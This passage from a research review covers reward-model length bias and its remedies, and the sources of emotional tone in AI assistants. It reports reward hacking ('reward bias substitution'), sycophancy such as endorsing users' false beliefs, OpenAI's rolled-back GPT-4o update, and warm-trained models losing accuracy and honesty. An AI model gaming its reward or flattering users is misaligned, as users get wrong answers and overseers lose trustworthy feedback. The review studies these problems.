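*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changed the reward model instead. The model produces a length score and a quality score, and is trained so that their sum predicts the raters' choices. Extra loss terms push the length score to track the number of tokens and the quality score to be unrelated to it. The researchers then discard the length score and train the assistant on the quality score alone.

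The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting the raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The reward model still identified the preferred response in 82% of pairs where it was the longer one, but in only 45% where it was the shorter one. An ordinary reward model scored 87% and 39%, so removing the correlation corrected only a small part of the imbalance.

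This is the only remedy covered here whose developers had people rate the assistant's new responses. Eight college students compared them with responses from baseline models, using 60 prompts at each of three typical lengths, and preferred the new method's responses at all three. The researchers matched the models' average response lengths and told the students to consider brevity. The study suggests the method gives better answers at a given length, but it can't show whether people want shorter ones. It also had little chance of catching answers that the method had cut too short, because the chosen models wrote at least as much as the starting model.

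### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer can also adjust a reward model's scores without changing the model itself. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) collects the scores of many responses, fits a smooth curve of the average score at each length, and subtracts the average for each response's length from its score. If 400-word responses score 0.83 more than 100-word ones on average, the correction removes that advantage. The correction takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on a single processor.

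Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can identify the better response, a version of the correction combined with a length penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points. When Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO, length-controlled win rates were about 7 to 9.5 points higher than with the uncorrected scores. They did not ask people to judge the responses.

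The method assumes that average quality is the same at every length. If longer answers are better on average, the correction also removes reward they earned. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested the method again on five reward models. Across all prompts, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four most advanced models now favoured shorter answers on general instructions, and all five favoured longer ones on school maths problems. The same correction was too strong for some tasks and too weak for others, and length-controlled win rates got worse in two cases and better in two.

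Developers also can't assume that a current reward model favours length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests this with school maths problems and solutions rewritten to be at least two or three times longer. An older reward model, DeBERTa, picked the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was verbose and 50% when it was concise. A newer one, AllenAI-Llama-8B, had the opposite bias, with figures of 56% and 81%, so a penalty on length would have made that bias worse. A correction aimed at the length signal inside the newer model raised its accuracy on verbose correct answers from 56% to 76% and barely changed its accuracy on concise ones.

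### Fitting the shape of the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, train a small network to predict a response's reward from its length alone, which gives an estimate of how the reward model's length bias changes with length. They then retrain the reward model to keep matching the raters' choices while making its scores as unrelated as possible to the network's predictions. They alternate between training the two models, so the estimate of the bias is updated as the reward model changes.

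The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. A fixed penalty per word would therefore penalise longer responses too much, as in the invented example.

After DPO with the corrected reward model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 174 tokens per response, against 254 with an ordinary reward model. Its win rate was also higher, at 67% against 62%, as was its length-controlled win rate, at 62% against 59%. A Gemma model's responses shortened by a similar proportion, with smaller gains in win rate. GPT-4 judged the responses, and questions that need long answers were not tested separately. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often want the detail that comes with length, in which case a reward unrelated to length would be the wrong target.

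### Questions that need a long answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, provide the clearest evidence of over-shortening. They argue that "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. Like Chen and colleagues, they split the reward into quality and length, but they keep both parts. A third component reads the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

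> reward = quality + weight for this prompt × length score

They compared this adaptive method with ODIN and with *balancing*, which removes training pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each corrected model to one trained with an ordinary reward model, and how often it preferred the ordinary one. The remaining comparisons were ties.

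| Method | Average output | All questions | Length-sensitive questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 125 tokens | 25% to 45% | 20% to 56% | 30% to 34% |
| ODIN | 206 tokens | 28% to 31% | 26% to 40% | 30% to 22% |
| Adaptive | 228 tokens | 37% to 28% | 40% to 30% | 34% to 26% |

The model's answers averaged 198 tokens before RLHF and 261 after ordinary RLHF. Balancing cut them to well below 198 tokens, and they lost badly to ordinary RLHF on questions that called for detail. ODIN did better on the other questions but also lost on those that called for detail. The adaptive method won on both kinds, with answers about 13% shorter than those from ordinary RLHF. A judge biased towards long answers would have favoured ordinary RLHF, so that bias can't explain the adaptive method's win, though it could explain part of the other two methods' losses.

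Bu and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the chosen or the rejected response was longer. This is a weakness, because a question could count as length-sensitive just because a rater had been swayed by padding. They also note that not every combination of model and data produces the length problem.

Balancing worked better on the technical forum, where Singhal and colleagues found that it cut the average output from 257 tokens to 148, and that the resulting answers won 57% of comparisons with those from ordinary RLHF. On WebGPT, it left the reward model with an accuracy of 53%, barely better than guessing. Technical answers may contain other signs of quality that a reward model can learn when length no longer helps.

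None of these methods has been tested on drafts that a user would send to someone else. The right length for such a draft depends on the recipient, but a prompt for a condolence note might be as short as one for a note about a late report. An adaptive reward model can account for the recipient only if the user describes the situation.

### Rewriting the same content at different lengths

In ordinary preference data, longer responses often contain more information, so it is hard to tell whether a rater wanted the information or just the length. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) separates the two by creating new pairs of responses. GPT-4o mini lengthened or shortened responses without changing their meaning, by adding or removing filler and repetition. It also wrote versions of the same length with worse content.

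The rewrites can show why a reward model preferred one response to another. Suppose it scores a long response A above a short response B, but scores B higher once A has been cut to B's length without losing any content. Length then probably decided the first result. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as biased if more than half of such rewrites reversed the ranking. By this rule, 47% of nearly 50,000 pairs were biased. The preferred response was clearly longer in all the pairs they selected, so the share among all preferences would probably be lower.

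They then retrained the reward model on the rewrites and used it to train an assistant. Its responses were 45% shorter than those of the same assistant trained with the original reward model. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 19% to 37%, and its ordinary win rate rose from 28% to 33%. The researchers' own version of ODIN produced even shorter responses but had a length-controlled win rate of only 12%, so shortness alone doesn't explain the improvement.

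These results come from a small model with 3 billion parameters, and the improved reward model was still poor, with close to chance accuracy (51%) on the first version of RewardBench. Kim and colleagues also checked it against votes from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response. The original reward model agreed with 25% of those votes and the new one with 49%, so the new model no longer favoured the longer response but matched people's preference for the shorter one only about as often as chance. Surprisingly, training with such a weak reward model still produced a much better assistant, so the result needs repeating with stronger models.

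People cast the votes, but the researchers did not have people judge the new assistant's responses. They also did not separate out questions that need detail, so the 45% cut could include some responses that became too short.

### What else changes when answers get shorter

Training a model to write shorter answers can also make them worse in ways that measuring length won't detect. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less reliable as a predictor of whether its answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

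The researchers argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score confident text highly. Dropping "I'm not certain, but" saves words and also tends to raise the answer's score. They call this *reward bias substitution* because optimisation shifts from exploiting one flaw in the reward to exploiting another.

Models may pad their answers when they are unsure. Borisov and colleagues mention earlier research on "verbosity compensation", which found that models often use more words than necessary even when told to be concise. The name suggests that the extra words make up for missing knowledge, but they could also come from habit. The penalty experiment suggests only that some of the length consists of hedges, which can be useful. In the note to Sam, "While timelines can always shift" is padding if Thursday is certain, but if the user has doubts about Thursday,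 Sam needs to know.

Disagreeing with a user also tends to take more words. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after accounting for the model and the post. Rewarding brevity could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not increase significantly in the penalty experiment.

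Most published tests would not detect such side effects. Many score a reward model on a fixed collection of responses, but training changes what the assistant writes, and the reward model must then score text unlike anything in the collection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that removes a bias and one that only shifts it to another bias can look identical on the fixed collection. They reviewed 30 published corrections for length and other biases, and none reported enough to rule out such a shift. Five made the results worse in at least one setting. Another twelve improved the trained assistant's results but did not check enough of its other habits. The researchers recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together in text written by the newly trained assistant.

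## Where does the emotional tone come from?

There is less evidence on why AI assistants' writing is emotional than on why it is wordy, partly because developers publish little about how they train for tone. The two best-supported explanations are that people tend to reward cheerful text and that developers deliberately train assistants to be warm. Some of the other proposed causes are only guesses based on the text assistants produce.

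| Proposed source | Evidence that it makes assistants more emotional | What developers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Approval signals, such as thumbs-up ratings | Moderate | OpenAI's account of one faulty update |
| Deliberate training for warmth | Strong that it works, but its share of any product's tone is unknown | The aim, with few details of the method |
| Instructions that set a persona | Strong that they work | OpenAI's account of a persona whose habits spread |
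| Caution training | Weak | No confirmation |
| Habits copied from marketing and self-help prose | Weak | No confirmation |

### Sycophancy and emotional intensity

Sycophancy differs from emotional intensity in that it concerns what an assistant endorses rather than how strongly it puts things. Suppose a user whose own mistake delayed a report asks whether it is fair to blame the finance team. "Yes, that's fair" is sycophantic but unemotional. "I'm so sorry, this must be an awful week, but finance sent its figures on time" is emotional but not sycophantic. "You have every right to be furious with them!" is both.

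In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested agreement and tone separately. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read one AI response that either sided with the poster or said the poster was wrong, written either in GPT-4o's usual style or in the casual tone of a close friend.

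Participants who read a response siding with them rated their own behaviour about two points more right on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The friendly tone had no significant effect on either measure. But it seems to have raised participants' trust in the AI's morals by about 0.4 points when the AI told them they were wrong, but not when it took their side.

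*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, covers three experiments with 2,405 people. According to the news site The Decoder, it again found that style did not change how participants judged their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), the sycophantic and neutral assistants had identical instructions about tone. The harms in these studies therefore come from endorsement, and they are not evidence that effusive wording causes the same harm.

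### What people reward

The best evidence that people reward emotional wording comes from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a Gemini model to sort responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

Those percentages exaggerate the effect of tone, because a cheerful response may also be longer or come from a better model. LMArena therefore predicted the votes from several features at once, including length, formatting and tone, while estimating the strength of each model. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. These coefficients are only roughly comparable because length and tone use different units, but tone clearly mattered much less than length, and emojis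 made almost no difference.

When LMArena did not control for length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042. Some of the apparent preference for enthusiasm was therefore a preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers. The votes are also observational, so very positive responses may have been better in ways that LMArena did not measure.

Visitors also slightly preferred very negative responses to neutral ones, giving them 54% of the votes. Arena suggests that some of these responses answered requests such as "Roast me", in which the visitor asked for harshness.

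A reward model trained on such votes could learn to favour positive wording, just as it learns to favour length. Emotionally expressive models, including Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, fell in the rankings once LMArena adjusted for tone and style. According to an LMArena statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), Meta had customised that version of Maverick "to optimize for human preference". This suggests that optimising for votes can produce an expressive model, but the statement does not explain how Meta customised the model or whether enthusiasm was a goal.

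### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest account from a developer concerns an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Late that night they changed its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

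*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two explanations, describes the update as an attempt to improve the model's default personality. The company had relied too much on short-term feedback, and the model's responses became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the training. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

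Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but individually harmless changes can add up. In an invented example, a frank response scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.5 on thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and thumbs-up ratings have 20%, the frank response wins by 0.66 to 0.64. If another change reduces the main reward's weight to 70%, the flattering response wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

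None of the evaluations OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user data and released the model. The company later said this was the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the user data look good.

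The episode is good evidence that approval signals can contribute to sycophancy, but weaker evidence about their effect on tone. OpenAI says the model also fuelled users' anger and reinforced negative emotions, so the problem went beyond compliments. OpenAI did not specify in either explanation what the testers had noticed about the model's tone or which change was responsible. It called its account an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up reward.

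### Training a model to sound warmer

Developers also make models warmer on purpose. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute point out that OpenAI asks for an "empathetic" and "engaging" assistant in its published guidelines, and that Anthropic describes a "warm relationship" with users. They trained five models to sound warmer to find out what else such training changes, and reported the results in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Their 2025 preprint had a more definite title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

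Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 responses in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o to imitate the rewrites. An automated measure scored how much each model's wording resembled the language of close relationships. The scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data, and human raters also found the trained models warmer.

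The warmer models made more mistakes than the original models, which had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for model and task, the average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, much higher than these averages.

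The gap grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing the user's sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The training had therefore increased sycophancy as well as warmth.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **General damage.** The warm models did about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and school maths, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
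- **Length.** The warm responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877. Adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points.
- **Training of any kind.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

The result for length also shows that a model can become warmer without becoming wordier, although the rewriting instructions had asked for few additions.

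*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduces the experiment's instructions, which call for "extremely warm" messages, like those of a user's "closest and most supportive friend", and for responses that validate the user's feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings might also learn to endorse false claims, although the two are different. Because the experiment changed tone and validation together, it does not show that strong emotional wording alone makes a model less accurate.

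### A dispute over the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the damage came from the training conversations. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source, then trained one version of each model on the original responses and another on warm rewrites. The table averages their results for three small models, based on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

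| Test | Before training | After training on original responses | After training on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

On these tests, training on warm responses reduced accuracy no more on average than training on ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the long, varied chats used for training and the short factual questions on the tests. When they trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, even the warm models lost little accuracy on most tests.

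This does not fully explain the earlier result. Training on cold rewrites of the same conversations did little harm. The models in that comparison were also larger, and Ibrahim and colleagues used about a tenth as many conversations, so their training may have disrupted the models less. A direct test would train the same large models on original, warm and cold responses.

Models trained to be warm on the smaller, better-matched dataset also showed some signs of being less honest. Shi and colleagues measured whether models under pressure to mislead would contradict answers they had given when asked neutrally. After warm training, honesty scores fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. Versions trained to vary their tone by subject did better. The researchers did not train a version on this dataset without changing the tone, so they can't say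 how much of the fall came from warmth.

Both groups agree that training can reliably make a model sound more empathetic. Shi and colleagues found that the warm version scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons across three models and six measures of empathy. The two groups disagree about how much accuracy the model loses as a result.

### Personas

A persona can change a model's tone without retraining. ChatGPT, for example, lets users choose a persona or adjust its warmth. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in the system prompt, accuracy fell, though the losses were smaller and less consistent than with retraining. Shi and colleagues found that a prompt asking for warmth in every response cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. A prompt asking for empathy only when the subject was emotional avoided that loss.

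Training a model to follow one persona can affect its other responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses, usually in playful metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin".

OpenAI found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style usually gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins or gremlins. These words became more common with the Nerdy instructions, and by nearly the same proportion without them. Developers sometimes reuse a model's own output as training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples used for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4.

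A warm persona's reassurance or exclamation marks might spread in the same way, but OpenAI has shown this only for creature metaphors. The investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1 was "oddly overfamiliar", but OpenAI did not publish a cause for this.

### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how accurate an assistant is with how much people like it. They tested GPT-5.4 mini with three personas and a *baseline* without persona instructions. They instructed the *objective* persona to put accuracy first and disagree when necessary, the *soft-sycophantic* persona to look for reasons to agree and raise concerns gently, and the *hard-sycophantic* persona never to contradict the user.

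All four answered between 53% and 54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The table also gives the results of an experiment in which 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four assistants.

| Persona | Correct after repeated pressure | Words users added to their emails | Gain in email quality, on a scale of 0 to 5 |
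|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 8.8 | 0.24 |

Each person wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, asked the assistant for feedback at least twice, and revised the draft themselves. The assistants could not rewrite the emails, so the experiment provides little evidence about the tone of AI-written drafts. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality, as graded by GPT-5.6 Sol. People with the objective assistant added more words than those with the soft-sycophantic one, even though the objective assistant was instructed to keep its own replies brief.

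Naveed and Fain measured approval separately from the email experiment, using ratings from 200 other people who discussed content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four assistants. On five-point scales, the objective assistant averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. It also scored lower for respect than each of the other three. The two sycophantic assistants did not score significantly higher than the baseline.

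These results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy tests and the conversations covered different subjects. They also don't isolate the effect of emotional tone. The objective assistant was told to skip unnecessary praise, while both sycophantic ones were told to be "warm" and "validating". Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked the disagreement, the way the assistant expressed it, or both. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated responses that sided with them about 9% higher for quality, so agreement probably explains at least part of the gap.

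A separate test of the same assistants is more relevant to feedback on writing. When a user said "I really like" a poem, argument or maths solution, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that were not ties, compared with 65% for the objective assistant. Much of the praise a user gets for a draft may therefore reflect what the user has already said about it. This is evidence of sycophancy rather than emotional tone, because the test compared only how favourable the feedback was.

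### Caution and borrowed phrases

Some unwanted reassurance may come from training models to be careful with people in distress. If that training is too broad, a model might comfort someone who only wanted an answer. This could explain why GPT-5.2 reassured users who had not asked for it, a behavior OpenAI later removed. However, no developer has published evidence that such training was the cause.

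Shi and colleagues found a related problem when they added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions. The original Llama model fell from 43% to 29% accuracy on medical reasoning, and sometimes recommended crisis-support resources instead of answering. Desperate wording caused the largest drop. This shows that a small model can respond too cautiously to emotional wording, but Shi and colleagues did not compare it with a version without safety training. Some of the lost accuracy could also come from the distraction of an extra sentence.

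The idea that assistants copy marketing and self-help prose has even less support. Pretraining text includes both, so models can reproduce phrases like "truly mean the world to me". But it also includes curt emails and technical manuals, so it can't by itself explain why an assistant defaults to one style. Wu and colleagues' review of verbal tics includes research on 16 models in which style varied with the model, the prompt and the language. This suggests that later training and instructions matter too. Other research in the review found AI-like vocabulary spreading through biomedical abstracts, but that doesn't show where the models learned it. To test the idea, a developer could count stock emotional phrases in the pretraining text, then measure how often the model uses them before and after each later stage of training.

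## Do users prefer longer answers?

People who compare AI answers side by side usually favour the longer one. Researchers have found this among survey participants, visitors to voting sites and doctors. It is less clear that people want the extra words themselves, because longer answers often contain more information, and a vote does not show whether the voter read to the end. Almost all of this evidence concerns replies to the user, not drafts for the user to send.

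### Ratings of answers to the same prompt

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed analysis. It uses PRISM, a public dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023. In each conversation, a participant typed an opening prompt, up to four models answered it, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers by 21 models, rated by 1,396 people in 35 countries.

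Chen and colleagues compared only answers to the same prompt. Suppose someone asks how to settle a new cat and rates the four answers 80, 60, 55 and 25. The average is 55, so the first answer is 25 points above it and the last is 30 below. The researchers tested whether answers rated above the average for their prompt also tended to be longer than the others. A generous rater or an easy question raises all four ratings together, so neither affects the result. They also adjusted for the model, the answer's position on the screen and other features of the text. Without the adjustment for the model, users could seem to prefer longer answers just because better models write more.

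After these adjustments, an answer that was one standard deviation longer (a typical amount of variation among answers to the same prompt) scored 5.56 points higher. Of the twelve features measured, length was the most strongly associated with ratings. The table gives the figures for eight of them.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
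| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Praise or validation phrases | +0.09 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

For comparison, a participant's highest and lowest ratings for the same prompt typically differed by 52 points, so length explains only a modest part of what people liked.

Cheerful wording made almost no difference, and neither did phrases such as "great question" or "I completely understand". The near-zero average effect didn't appear to come from some people liking these phrases and others disliking them. These results fit LMArena's finding that tone affected votes much less than length did. However, Chen and colleagues used word lists, which can't distinguish a well-judged kind remark from a hollow one.

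The figure for length does not separate the effect of more information from the effect of padding. A comparison from later in each conversation comes closer to isolating length, because participants rated two answers from the same model. The longer answer still tended to score higher, but by only 1.84 points per standard deviation.

Participants also tended to describe longer answers as more factual. A count of specific details (numbers and capitalised words per 100 words) was almost unrelated to how factual an answer seemed. Length may therefore make an answer look well informed, although the count is a crude measure of information and does not measure whether the details are correct.

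### What people said about length

Before their conversations, the PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They were not asked about length, but many brought it up in their written comments afterwards. Chen and colleagues found that 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. They also found that 32% praised an answer for its detail and 12% for its brevity.

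The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers searched the comments with fixed rules that missed most requests. A manual check of 222 sampled comments suggested that the rules caught only about 22% of requests for shorter answers and 18% of requests for longer ones. About a quarter of the requests they flagged were false alarms. The rules seem to have missed both kinds at similar rates, so more people probably wanted longer answers than shorter ones, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

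People who asked for brevity also gave length less weight in their ratings. Suppose someone asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations and never asked for longer ones. The analysis predicts that an extra standard deviation of length would raise this person's rating by about 1.2 points less than it would for someone who made no such requests. The increase would still be more than four points, so people who occasionally complain about long answers may still rate them higher. The analysis predicts that length would have no effect only for someone who asked for brevity in nearly every conversation.

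The link also held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations, so it does not depend on people explaining ratings they had already given. Requests for a shorter answer did not reliably coincide with a lower weight on length in the same conversation, but there were few such requests, so an effect within a single conversation would be hard to detect.

### Short answers from 2023

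The main limit of the PRISM data is that the answers were short, with a median of 57 words, about half the length of the effusive note to Sam. The models also had a length cap, and about 13% of the answers stopped mid-sentence. Wanting more detail was often reasonable in those conditions. The results do not show that people would prefer 600 words to 300.

Chen and colleagues measured length as the logarithm of the word count, so their model treats an increase from 30 words to 60 as equivalent to one from 300 to 600. That is a sensible way to fit data on short answers, but it cannot show whether doubling a long answer helps as much as doubling a short one. A tenth paragraph might only repeat an explanation that the second one added.

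Reading time also matters more as answers get longer. At about 240 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed, a 57-word answer takes about 14 seconds, and a participant could read all four in a minute. Going from 300 words to 600 adds 75 seconds to every answer. Someone who asks twenty questions a day would spend an extra 25 minutes reading or start to skim.

A rating given as soon as an answer appears may not reflect most of the effort of reading a long answer, because the rater can reward it for looking thorough without reading it all. Raters also don't usually have to use the answer, so their ratings may not reflect how hard it is to find one instruction among twelve paragraphs while trying to fix a broken boiler.

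### Votes on newer models

Voting sites provide evidence from more recent models and from people asking their own questions. The best known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena). LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the site adjusts its rankings for style. The site adds terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the formula that predicts each vote, much as Dubois and colleagues did for LLM judges, so that length no longer raises a wordy model's score.

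The site measures the difference in length between answers A and B as a proportion of their combined length:

> length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

By this formula, comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33, while comparing 520 tokens with 500 gives only 0.02. LMSYS then normalised these differences so it could compare the effects of length and formatting. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage in normalised length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%.

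Much of the apparent appeal of lists also came from length. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be longer.

Even a modest advantage can change a ranking when many models have similar scores. After the adjustments for length and formatting, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the adjustment may also remove credit for quality. A worked solution to a reasoning problem, for example, may be longer and better than a bare answer.

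The preference for length persisted as models improved over the following year. LMArena's length coefficient was 0.238 in April 2025, close to the 2024 figure. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, describes the effects of style as "fairly stable". As in the PRISM analysis, the coefficient treats a 600-word answer against a 300-word one the same as a 60-word answer against a 30-word one, so it does not show whether the preference weakens among long answers.

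Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives results for much larger differences in length. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, runs a chat application that occasionally offers users two answers to their latest message and lets them choose one or declare a tie. Users chose an answer 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 words, or roughly six minutes of reading.

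This is some of the best evidence that people can prefer longer answers even at lengths well beyond the range of the PRISM answers. But the percentages are raw win rates, and the models that wrote more may also have been better in other ways. Some of the longest answers may have contained code or documents that the user needed in full. When Scale AI adjusted the ranking for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from joint second to joint first.

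Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but notes that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. If users do make that association, they can favor an answer because it seems to have taken more effort, even when they had to wait longer for it.

### Doctors and long answers

Experts also tend to prefer longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two AI answers to a medical question without knowing which model wrote each. At least 736 clinicians took part, and the answers they chose tended to be longer. They also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness on a scale from −2 to 2, where a negative score meant a clinically significant failure.

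Elhassan and colleagues found that long answers failed much more often than short ones, both on accuracy (50% versus 24%) and on harmlessness (50% versus 23%). Length did not necessarily cause the extra failures. Complicated cases call for longer answers and are easier to get wrong, and an answer that makes more claims has more chances to make a false one. These rates are also hard to reconcile with the study's results for individual models, none of which failed on harmlessness more than 18% of the time. The contrast between long and short answers is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

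The title *Preferred, Not Safer* is too strong as a description of individual choices. In the roughly 5,200 comparisons with full ratings, clinicians rated the answer they preferred as more harmless in 54%, equally harmless in 42% and less harmless in only 4%. They rated it as more accurate in 61% and less accurate in only 2%. When they rated both answers as equally harmless, something other than safety decided their choice.

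Elhassan and colleagues tested what might explain the choices by predicting them from different sets of features. Predictions based on length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly above the 0.551 for predictions based on accuracy and harmlessness. They call the first set "surface" features, but clarity and completeness, which the clinicians scored, are real merits in a medical answer. The comparison does not show how much length contributed by itself.

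Another result suggests that long answers are harder to judge. Clinicians tended to prefer the more accurate models when answers were short (rank correlation 0.62), but their preferences had almost no correlation with accuracy when answers were long (0.01). Errors may be easier to miss in a long answer, though the correlations come from only about a dozen models, which did not all answer the same questions.

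### Skimming answers and valuing them

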